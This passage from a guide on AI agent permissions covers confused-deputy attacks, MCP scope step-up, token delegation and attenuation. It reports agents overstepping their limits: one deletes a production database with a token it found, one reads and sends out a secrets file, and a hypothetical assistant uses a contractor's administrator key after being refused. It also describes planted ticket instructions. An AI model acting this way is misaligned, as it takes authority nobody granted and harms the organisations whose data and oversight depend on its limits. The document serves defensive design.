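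A sandbox with a read-only file system would have saved the five files in the tidying task, because the operating system would have blocked the deletion. It would not have prevented the branch deletion or the billing grant, which changed systems outside the sandbox, and it would not protect the shop's order records, which are also on another machine. Blocking network access would cover these cases, but it would also stop the agent from listing the server's branches. Anthropic notes that anything requiring network access breaks a sandbox's isolation, and that each new capability needs configuring.

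Staging, unlike the other controls, lets the agent prepare a write. The agent puts its proposed change in a holding area, and somebody with the authority commits it later. Version control already works this way for code, as long as the agent can't merge its own changes.

Trofimov and Novikov catalogue ways effects can escape before a task is settled. In one example, an agent sends a job offer while approval is pending, and the approval is then denied. In another, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did. In a third, one of two parallel attempts at the same task provisionally reserves a meeting room, and the other sends invitations that name the room. The first attempt is then cancelled and releases the room.

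Holding an effect back requires support from the tool, such as a trial run or a reservation that expires. According to Trofimov and Novikov, MCP's standard annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities they consider necessary. Some tasks also can't be staged from start to finish. For example, an agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer.

The change of address is easier to stage. The assistant could attach "14 Mill Lane?" to the order as a proposal for the employee to accept or reject. The warehouse would have to print labels only from the committed record, because otherwise the parcel could go to the proposed address before the employee has reviewed the change.

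## Credentials an agent finds or inherits

A read-only token limits an agent only while the agent uses that token. Credential broadening occurs when the agent picks up a stronger token partway through a task and acts with more authority than its session began with. An agent can also start out with rights that its user lacks. Programs with more rights than their users caused problems long before language models existed, and the standard account is about a compiler.

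### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare's staff installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
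2. The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file, `(SYSX)STAT`. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which covered every file in its own directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
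5. The compiler asked the operating system to open `(SYSX)BILL` for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Its authority came from both the user who ran it and its licence. The programmers meant it to use the licence for writing statistics and the user's authority for writing debugging output. However, the compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. It could only request the file by name, and the operating system granted access if either authority allowed it.

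Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write to SYSX either, since somebody with rights to that directory might want output in it. Refusing `(SYSX)BILL` by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

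Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. This would have protected the billing file, but some of the company's applications needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Ambient authority and capabilities

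Ambient authority is permission that a program uses without naming it. The program requests an action, and the system checks whether any permission the program holds allows it. Web browsers also rely on ambient authority, which cross-site request forgery exploits. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as her bank, and the browser automatically attaches her login. Rajani, Garg and Rezk count this among the common confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

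Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler another for the file where she wanted it written. She couldn't give it a capability for the billing file because she wouldn't have one. The compiler would no longer use file names, so a user couldn't direct it to a file without also giving it permission to write there.

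Rajani and colleagues make the difference exact. In their model, code runs with a maximum authority ρ, and each resource r has an owner O(r). Code may write to r only if

ρ ≥ O(r),

which means that the code's authority is at least as high as the owner's. An access control system checks this condition when the code tries to write. Their capability system checks it earlier, when the code first obtains a reference through which it could write. Under access control, Tymshare's user can hold a reference to the billing file that is useless to her and pass it to the compiler, whose authority is high enough. Under capabilities, she can't obtain the reference in the first place.

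Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack, because an attacker can influence a choice without handing over a reference. Suppose the shop gave its support assistant a separate capability for each order with an open ticket. A customer can't put a capability in a ticket, but she can write "my order is 1183" when that order is somebody else's, and the assistant may then pick the wrong capability from those it holds. They found restrictions under which capabilities would stop all such attacks, but the restrictions make their programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. They suggest tracking where values came from instead.

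The access tokens that agents use are like capabilities in that whoever holds a bearer token can use it. But the token usually doesn't identify the resource, which the request names separately, as requests did at Tymshare.

### Keys an agent comes across

Anthropic calls its case of an agent searching for other tokens after an authentication error "credential exploration". It blocks such searches because the tokens might be meant for a different task. Its definition of overeagerness also gives the example of an agent using a credential it happened to find.

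Anthropic's default exceptions to its blocking rules include "standard credential flows", which presumably cover logging in with the credential that someone set up for the job. The distinction is therefore between using a key that somebody supplied for the task and looking for any key that works. An observer may struggle to tell the two apart, because both can begin with opening a configuration file.

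Sometimes an agent has good reason to open a file that holds more credentials than it needs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports such a case from NordLayer, a security vendor. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service.

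When the assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. TechRadar doesn't report that the assistant used any of these extra credentials. NordLayer's monitoring product found the case, and TechRadar doesn't mention confirmation by any other organisation.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent used a key it had come across at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a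 unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for `volumeDelete`. The deletion erased the production database and the backups stored with it. Crane says it took nine seconds and that Railway did not ask for confirmation.

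PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already could.

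The evidence for the different parts of the story varies.

| Detail | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it | Crane and Railway |
| The token gave access to far more than the work required | Crane and Railway |
| The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch | Crane |
| The token was for managing domains and lay in an unrelated file | Crane |
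| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation, as Crane quotes it |
| Railway recovered the data | Crane and Railway |

The agent's explanation is the weakest of these. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken its own rules. A model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. The agent crossed a boundary by using a key that nobody had given it, whether or not it guessed. If it did guess, it also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect.

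Sources also differ on the date of the deletion, which was almost certainly Friday 24 April. Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, is dated 27 April, when the story was already in the news.

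A more important disagreement concerns the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that they can be limited to a workspace, or to a project and an environment within it, and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane still seems to have a point about operations, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth.

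Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The two sides meant different things by "access". Crane was right that nobody had given the agent permission to use the token. But the agent could reach the file that held the token, so its authority already included the power to delete the database when the task began.

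The command that deleted the volume included the token and the volume's identifier separately. Railway's service only had to check that the token covered that volume. If the agent had held a capability for only the staging storage, a wrong guess about the identifier could not have affected production.

### Agents that run with their builder's rights

An agent may also hold a strong credential because somebody deliberately connected it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming, the person who builds an agent, called its maker, can connect a tool using their own credentials. The tool still runs with those credentials when somebody else uses the agent. Microsoft's documentation warns that this user might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

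Suppose the shop's finance manager builds an agent that can look up invoices and supplier contracts, connects it with her own login and shares it with all staff. A warehouse worker asks what the shop pays for packaging, and the agent answers from a contract he isn't allowed to open. This happens without the worker tricking anyone or the agent searching for credentials. The worker gains access through the agent, whose own access stays the same throughout the session. The manager's permission to read the contract didn't necessarily include permission to share it.

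This case is the closest match to Hardy's compiler because the agent works for one person with another's permissions. The service that holds the contracts receives only the manager's login.

By default, makers can choose whether an agent uses their own credentials or the user's. An administrator can remove the first option, so that the agent asks each user to sign in and can do only what that user's account allows. itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice gives 25 August 2026 as the general release date for this control. Removing the option immediately affects every agent in the environment, and agents that run overnight or on a schedule will fail because no user is there to sign in. The control therefore suits an agent that answers questions from staff, but one that produces a nightly stock report needs some other credential.

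Such a report would typically run under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Credential Management* (2026) reports that these accounts often keep the permissions developers gave them for testing, and that most platforms log an agent's actions under the account whose credential it used. An investigator looking into the leaked contract would find the finance manager's name, and perhaps no record of the warehouse worker's question. An agent can also keep running after the person who made it has left the company.

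An agent running with its maker's credentials crosses a trust boundary only when it gives the user more than the owner of the data agreed to share. Organisations often want an agent to do things its users can't do directly. For example, a salesperson without a login to the warehouse database may still be allowed to ask whether a coat is in stock. A stock-checking agent is probably safe in this respect if its tool returns one number, but not if it can run any query on the database. Obsidian Security, which sells software for finding these problems, therefore goes too far in arguing that every agent running with its maker's credentials is a confused deputy by default.

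Oversharing seems common enough for Microsoft to act on it. In a security post, Microsoft (2026) says it repeatedly sees agents that are exposed too widely or have excessive privileges, often because of small, well-intentioned choices. A July product roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026) lists a planned feature that would detect an agent's reliance on its maker's credentials before the maker shares the agent.

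### Users who ask for a way round

In NordLayer's other case, according to TechRadar, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, where her company kept its documentation. The company's official MCP connection appeared to block this, so she asked the assistant whether creating an API token would provide another route. It confirmed that this worked.

The assistant didn't search for a credential or mistake whose authority it was using. If the employee could already open the pages in her browser, the new token may not have given the assistant any access that she lacked. But if the block was deliberate, she bypassed the company's decision about what assistants may read. TechRadar says only that the connection "appeared" to prevent access, which a faulty setup could also explain.

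A check that compares an agent's actions with the user's instructions would do badly here, because the user plainly asked for the new route. But she may not have been entitled to permit it, and her message doesn't show who is entitled to approve what. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees. That is a reason both to give agents the rules and to enforce those rules in Confluence itself, which could refuse newly created tokens until an administrator approves them.

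The assistant could still have handled the question better by telling her that the official connection was blocked, that it didn't know why, and that an administrator would know.

### Whether broad tokens are to blame

An obvious objection is that the fault lies with the tokens. Railway's service handled the PocketOS request exactly as it would have handled one from a script. If the token had worked only for domains, the agent's mistake would have ended in an error message. On this view, agents are just the latest programs to encounter a badly designed permission. Hardy's story supports this, since he blamed the licence rather than the code that wrote the output.

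Much of this is right, and narrowing the tokens is probably the first fix to make. A narrower token limits what an agent can do, whatever its reason for making a call. Crane says his agent's instructions included explicit safety rules, but the deletion went ahead anyway. Narrower tokens would have helped much more in some cases than in others, though.

| Case | What a narrower token would have prevented | What would have remained |
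|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion, if the token covered only domains | Removing a production domain, or a search for another token |
| The file with the GitLab token | Some of the harm if a thief obtained the other credentials | The assistant reading and sending the whole file |
| An agent with its maker's rights | Actions that the agent never needed | Users seeing data that only the maker may see |
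| Confluence | Changes to the pages, if the token were read-only | The assistant reading pages despite the block |

The entry in the PocketOS row depends on how the token is limited. Limiting it to staging would have protected the production database, but Crane made the token to manage the domains of the company's services, some of which were presumably in production. With a token limited to production but not to particular operations, the agent might still have deleted the volume.

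In the other rows, whether access is appropriate depends on who is asking or why, which a token's scopes can't specify. Even if the finance manager's agent had a token that could only read contracts, it would still answer the warehouse worker's question.

An agent that can reach ten narrowly scoped tokens has the combined permissions of all ten, so a folder full of them may be as dangerous as a single administrator key.

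Even for PocketOS, the objection leaves out how the token came to be used. The token was in a file, and an ordinary deployment script would have stopped with an error at the credential mismatch instead of searching other files for a credential that worked. An agent can do this search because it chooses its next step from whatever it has just read, including an error message. Narrower tokens will produce more of these errors, and Anthropic's agent began its search after an authentication error. A company that tightens its tokens therefore also needs to decide what its agents do when a service refuses them. The safest default is to stop and report the refusal.

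### The support assistant and the administrator key

The shop's developer has removed the address argument from `get_order`, so the assistant can no longer change an order through a lookup. The employee has called the customer about order 1182 and confirmed that she lives at 14 Mill Lane. The employee then tells the assistant to correct the address.

The assistant calls `update_order` and gets the usual 403 error. It looks through its working folder for an explanation and opens the configuration file where the contractor left the administrator key. The `update_order` tool has an optional key argument that the developer once used for testing. The assistant calls the tool again, this time passing the administrator key. The order service saves the new address, and the assistant reports that it has made the correction.

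This time the employee did ask for the change, the new address is right and the parcel will arrive. The assistant still crossed a trust boundary by using the key, because the employee's request for a new address didn't authorise it to act as the shop's administrator. She could not have authorised that, since the shop had issued the key to a contractor for installing software.

The good result also hides some damage. The order service's log now shows a change by the administrator, so anyone who investigates it later will start with the contractor. The key is now part of the prompt, which the harness sends to the model's provider on every further call, and it may stay there for the rest of the session. If the next ticket asks the shop to cancel three orders, a 403 error will no longer stop the assistant, as it would have this morning.

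Small changes to this example illustrate the other problems. If the employee were a trainee whose login could only view orders, she would have gained an administrator's permissions by asking a routine question, much as Tymshare's user gained the compiler's permissions. If she had told the assistant to use the key in the configuration file, her instruction would have been clear, but she would still have had no right to give it.

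The shop or the developer could have prevented this. The contractor needed full access to install the software, so a narrower key might not have been practical, but a key that expired at the end of the job would have been. The shop could also have kept credentials out of any folder the assistant could open. The developer could have removed the optional argument, so that only the harness could attach a credential to a call. The assistant then couldn't have used the key unless it had a command line or another tool that could send arbitrary requests.

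Catching the assistant as it opened the file would be harder, because reading files in the working folder is part of its job and a harness like Anthropic's auto mode would let the read through. A harness could borrow the idea of checking references when code obtains them, and blank out anything that looks like a key before adding a file's text to the prompt. This would catch keys in familiar formats but miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. The call that presents the key is easier to check, because the harness can refuse any credential other than the one that belongs to the session.

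The assistant could also have taken the much easier option of telling the employee that it wasn't allowed to change orders. She could then have corrected the address herself, or asked whoever manages the shop's tokens to grant the missing scope.

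## How a session's permissions grow and pass to other agents

When a service refuses a call because a scope is missing, the harness can ask for that scope instead of looking for another key. MCP calls this step-up authorisation. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists it among the major changes in the November 2025 edition, and the maintainers revised the rules in the edition of 28 July 2026. That edition is still the latest, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.

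Somebody approves each increase in a session's permissions, so an increase isn't necessarily a trust-boundary crossing. But the extra permissions can remain after the task that justified them ends, and can pass to other agents that never needed them.

### Asking for a missing scope

Suppose the shop has deleted the contractor's administrator key and now offers its ticket and order tools through an MCP server. The employee again asks the assistant to correct the address on order 1182. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), this takes five steps:

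1. The assistant requests `update_order`, and the client sends the call to the server with the session token.
2. The server finds that the token has no scope for changing orders. It replies with error 403 and the code `insufficient_scope`, and names the scope it needs, `orders:write`.
3. The client adds `orders:write` to the scopes it has requested before.
4. The client sends the employee to the authorisation server's page in her browser, where she approves or refuses the combined list.
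5. If she approves, the authorisation server issues a new token, and the client retries the original call.

Here a person decides whether the assistant gets more authority, which didn't happen when it used the administrator key. The authorisation server can also check whether that person is entitled to grant the scope, so it could refuse a trainee whose login only allows viewing orders. The client, which is ordinary software, handles the credentials, so the model never has to choose one.

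If a client's request is refused, it should retry no more than a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent. A program that acts on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may give up immediately.

Not every agent has this route. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and under the specification, local servers, which run on the user's own machine, should take their credentials from the environment. Anthropic's agent searched there, among other places, for other tokens after its authentication error. Some clients have also lacked the flow. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, a Cursor user describes having to log out and redo the whole consent process to add a write scope. This is one report about one version, but a user in that position has a reason to request every scope at the start.

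### Why the set of scopes only grows

The third step is a union of sets. The session begins with {`tickets:read`, `orders:read`}, and the server demands {`orders:write`}. The new token carries

{`tickets:read`, `orders:read`} ∪ {`orders:write`} = {`tickets:read`, `orders:read`, `orders:write`}.

In general, if Sₙ is the set after n demands and Dₙ₊₁ is the next demand, then Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Dₙ₊₁. A union never removes anything, and no other step in the flow does either. The support assistant's day might look like this:

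| Time | Task | Scope demanded | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Find a parcel | None | `tickets:read`, `orders:read` |
| 10:00 | Correct the address on order 1182 | `orders:write` | The same two and `orders:write` |
| 11:30 | Refund a broken lamp | `refunds:write` | The same three and `refunds:write` |
| 15:00 | Find another parcel | None | All four |

At three o'clock the assistant does the same kind of lookup as it did at nine, but its token can now change any order and pay refunds. If a ticket contains a planted instruction to redirect a parcel and the assistant follows it, the server will accept the change. The employee granted `orders:write` for a single correction to order 1182, but the scope's name includes neither the order number nor the reason for the change.

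In a more drastic example from WorkOS, which sells login software, an agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The call succeeds because the user granted the agent an `admin:write` scope three hours earlier. WorkOS complains that the server has no standard way to check that the user is still present, a problem that step-up authorisation doesn't address.

The flow also includes scopes the client has previously requested, even if nobody granted them. If the employee refuses `refunds:write` in the morning, she may well see it on the list again in the afternoon.

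Expiry does not reliably remove permissions. An access token might last an hour, but the client may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user. The new tokens normally have the same scopes unless the client asks for fewer. Without a refresh token, the client has to send the employee back to the consent page, but the specification recommends that it include the scopes she granted before in its request. She can then drop `orders:write`, but only if she notices it in the list.

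MCP doesn't provide another natural point at which to discard the token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July edition removed sessions from the protocol, and each request is now self-contained. The harness still has its own session, so it would have to discard the token when that session or the task ends.

A separate token for one task would narrow the permissions more reliably. The client would keep its original read-only token, obtain a second one for the address correction, use it for that call and discard it. At three o'clock the assistant would again have only read access. This seems compatible with the specification, which recommends the union but also lets clients handle the error "in other, appropriate ways". However, the user would see another consent page the next time an address needed correcting.

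### The case for keeping earlier scopes

The union rule solves a problem that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. He traced it while building an MCP server for the software company WunderGraph and testing the server with an example client from MCP's own TypeScript toolkit. The server had one tool for listing employees, which required `employees:read`, and another for updating an employee's mood, which required `employees:write`.

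The client connected with the `employees:read` scope and listed the employees. When it tried the update, the server required `employees:write`, so the client requested only that scope and received a token that could write but no longer read. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed, so the client requested only that scope and lost write access. This cycle repeated endlessly, opening the browser for authorisation each time, because a line of code replaced the old scopes with the new one instead of adding to them.

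To avoid this, the specification at the time called for servers to include the client's existing scopes in each demand. Soormally objected that a server would then have to track what each client already had, and that a demand for `employees:write` should describe only what the update needs. He proposed that servers state the scopes an operation needs and that clients accumulate them. The July edition adopts his proposal, and Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the release candidate, lists the clarification among six changes to authorisation.

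Long tasks strengthen the case for keeping earlier permissions at each step-up. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an agent may work across several systems, discover partway through that it needs another permission, and continue long after the user has stopped watching. If the agent lost its earlier permissions each time, it would have to keep stopping to ask for them again.

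I think this shows that a client with only one token has to keep its earlier scopes, but not that a client should have only one token. Soormally's client would also have escaped the loop by keeping its read token and using a second token for the update. The July edition makes this fairly practical, because a server should name all the scopes an operation needs in one demand, and the client can request exactly those for the second token. The client then has to track which token goes with which tool, which is more work for its developer than taking a union of scopes.

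### Limiting where a token works and what it permits

Audience binding limits a token to one service. Under an OAuth extension called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707), a client requesting a token names the service it intends to use the token with. MCP requires clients to do this and servers to check that the tokens they receive were issued for them.

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a second MCP server, run by a courier, to track parcels. Audience binding requires the client to get a separate token for the courier's server, and that token doesn't work on the shop's server. Without audience binding, if the client sent the courier's server the token for the shop's orders, the courier could use it to read the orders, and so could anyone who had broken into the courier's systems.

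MCP also bans servers from passing through tokens they receive from clients. If the shop's MCP server needs to call a warehouse system, it needs its own token for the warehouse. It must not forward the token from the assistant's client, because that token's audience is the MCP server. If the warehouse accepted that token, it would be accepting permission that the employee gave for a different service, and its log might not show that the MCP server made the call.

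Neither rule limits what a token can do at the service it is meant for. The assistant's four-scope token has the correct audience all afternoon, so a thief could use it at the shop's server.

A more detailed request could limit the token to one change. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), another OAuth extension, lets a client describe the permission it wants as structured data in a field called `authorization_details`. For the corrected address, the shop could define a type like this:

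```json
{
  "type": "order_change",
  "actions": ["update_address"],
  "order": "1182",
  "new_address": "14 Mill Lane"
}
```

The employee would approve this particular change, and the order service would have to check each call against that change. A planted instruction to redirect order 1183 would then fail, even if it arrived a minute later. But somebody has to define a type for each kind of action and write the code that enforces it, whereas a scope is just a name.

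MCP's step-up reply lists scopes but has no field for `authorization_details`. Lombardo and colleagues (2025) drafted an OAuth extension that would let a service list the missing details when it refuses a request, but that version of the draft expired on 1 January 2026.

### Handing a task to another agent

Agents often split up work. The support assistant might ask a delivery agent to fix a problem with a parcel, and the delivery agent might ask an address checker to check the postcode. The simplest way to give the delivery agent the access it needs is to pass it the assistant's token, but then the delivery agent can do everything the assistant can.

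With OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a program presents a token it already holds to the authorisation server and asks for a different one, possibly with fewer scopes or another audience. The program can also present a second token that identifies whoever will use the new one, and the server decides what to issue.

If the new token uses *impersonation*, it identifies only the employee, so the order service can't distinguish the delivery agent from her. If it uses *delegation*, the employee is still the token's subject, but a field called `act` (short for "actor") identifies the delivery agent. The service can then apply rules for that agent, and its log shows both who gave the permission and who used it. If the delivery agent passes the work on to the address checker, the next token lists the address checker as the current actor, with the delivery agent recorded inside that entry.

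This would have helped when the finance manager's agent used her login to answer a warehouse worker's question. If the agent had exchanged a token from the worker instead, the contract service would have received both his name and the agent's, and could have refused the request because he has no right to open the contract.

The standard treats earlier actors in the chain as information only, so a service isn't supposed to refuse a call because of an agent further back. Recording an actor also doesn't reduce what it can do. Whether the new token is narrower than the old one depends on what the client requests and what the authorisation server's policy allows.

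Attenuation is the rule that authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. A delegate receives at most the intersection of what the delegator holds and what the subtask needs. If Aₖ is the authority of the agent at step k and Nₖ₊₁ is what the next subtask needs, then

Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ ∩ Nₖ₊₁.

Suppose the assistant has `tickets:read`, `orders:read` and `orders:write` when it asks the delivery agent to correct the address on order 1182 and print a new label. The delivery agent then asks the address checker to compare the address on the order with the one in the customer's ticket.

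| Delegate | What the delegator holds | What the subtask needs | What the delegate receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent | `tickets:read`, `orders:read`, `orders:write` | `orders:read`, `orders:write`, `labels:print` | `orders:read`, `orders:write` |
| Address checker | `orders:read`, `orders:write` | `tickets:read`, `orders:read` | `orders:read` |

The assistant never had `labels:print`, so the delivery agent has to get that scope from someone entitled to grant it. The assistant does hold `tickets:read`, but the address checker doesn't get it because the delivery agent between them doesn't have it. If the order's delivery notes contain a planted instruction to change the address, the checker can't carry it out because it has no write scope. It could have changed the address if it had been given a copy of the assistant's token.

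Without `tickets:read`, the checker has nothing to compare the address with. The assistant could copy the customer's sentence into its request, but text from a ticket can then look like an instruction from a colleague.

Some tokens enforce attenuation without a trip to the authorisation server. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, such as "only order 1182". Each new signature is computed from the previous signature and the new caveat:

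signatureₖ₊₁ = HMAC(signatureₖ, caveatₖ₊₁).

HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A delegate that receives only the latest signature can therefore add a caveat but can't recover any earlier signature. The service, which knows the original secret, recomputes the whole chain of signatures and checks every caveat.

Attenuation depends partly on who decides what the subtask needs. If the delivery agent's model decides, an attacker who controls the model can claim that the address checker needs every permission. The intersection still prevents the delivery agent from passing on permissions it lacks. The rule also works only if the delegate has no other credentials. If the address checker has its own service account with access to every ticket, the narrow token won't limit its access.

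### What existing systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked for attenuation and related protections in existing agent software. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority that somebody delegated to it. From four threats (a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent) they derive eight requirements:

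- a traceable chain back to a person's grant
- authority that only narrows at each hand-off
- tokens that work only for the program that received them
- short token lifetimes
- automatic replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a complete log that shows any tampering
- access decisions made outside the model

The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and observed whether its out-of-scope tool calls went through. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, two similar frameworks, and read the July 2026 specification for MCP. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default and left them to developers. MCP did better because of its short-lived tokens and audience binding, but it had no narrowing of permissions at each hand-off and no record of a chain between agents.

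The finding about the frameworks seems fairly reliable, since it concerns whether a feature exists in a particular version, and none of the three is presented as an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite Mellafe Zuvic, who independently audited LangGraph and two other toolkits and found that they don't check each call's actual arguments by default. The scores for MCP are less certain because the paper rates it in two tables, which differ on replacing keys, revocation and logging.

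They also compared nine identity and delegation standards, including Token Exchange and macaroons, and found that none met all eight requirements. They found no standard way to combine them so that each hand-off produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to its recipient, with enforcement outside the model.

To show that such a combination is possible, they wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. The broker is a program that issues the tokens and checks every tool call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it received the main agent's token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less time than a call to a model.

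The 8,100 is the number of actions in their artificial environment, so the ratio has no meaning outside it. A sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on the size of the system, and that result does carry over. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and they have not released the broker, connected it to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. The broker also only partly prevents confused-deputy attacks. It blocks an agent that strays outside its delegated task, but an agent with permission to change the address on order 1182 can still enter an attacker's address.

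Available protections are often missing or flawed in practice. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40% exposed tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each server's OAuth implementation.

### Official guidance on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for agents but has not yet published a full practice guide. In August 2026 it began a series of posts with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). According to a summary in the Japanese publication @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns against giving agents their users' credentials, because nobody can then tell who acted. It favours short-lived, minimal permissions for short-lived agents. It mentions Rich Authorization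 Requests, and also Transaction Tokens, which carry a permission's context through a chain of calls. It also says that consumer services have not settled how to tell a person from that person's agent.

The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the post's ten tenets give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, because "guardrails alone are insufficient". This is close to what Dantuluri and Sundi require. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and plans demonstrations before it publishes the practice guide.

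NIST has finished more general guidelines on tokens, which Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes. The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, and cover signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and logging for automated services as well as people. They would help the shop if somebody stole the assistant's token, but are less useful if the assistant misuses a genuine one.

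Carleton (2026) announced in June, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that an MCP extension for managing companies' access centrally was stable. An organisation's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, controls which MCP servers each employee can use, and she gets them all through a single login. The extension spares her repeated consent pages and lets someone with the authority to grant access make the decision. However, if an administrator grants `orders:write` to all support staff this way, the assistant could start every morning with the scope it previously had to request.

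## When retrieved text turns into an outbound action

Scopes, audience binding and attenuation limit which operations an agent can call, but not what it writes into a permitted call. The shop's assistant is already allowed to send email, so a ticket can affect whether it sends one, who receives it and what it contains.

Retrieved text can shape an outbound action in three ways. It can be an instruction that causes the agent to take the action. It can be a parameter, which supplies a value the action uses, such as an address or account number. It can also be content that the agent sends out, for example in the body of an email.

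### Three flows in one ticket

Suppose an employee wants only a summary of a shop's open tickets. One ticket, under a customer's name, asks the shop to email her complete order history to a new address, and the assistant sends it. The ticket caused the email and supplied the address, and the order records that the assistant had retrieved left the shop. Each of these three flows can also occur alone.

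| Flow | What the employee asks for | What the assistant does | Question that exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A summary of the open tickets | Emails the history to the address already on the customer's account | Did anyone entitled to ask for an email do so? |
| Parameter | An email giving the customer her order history | Sends it to the address in the ticket | Where did the address come from? |
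| Content | An email asking the courier where a parcel is | Pastes the customer's whole order history into it | May the courier have this data? |

The email in the instruction row probably does little harm, since the customer receives her own data at an address the shop already had. In the parameter row, a check on whether the employee wanted an email sent would pass, because she did. In the content row, the email should be sent and the recipient is right, but the body is wrong.

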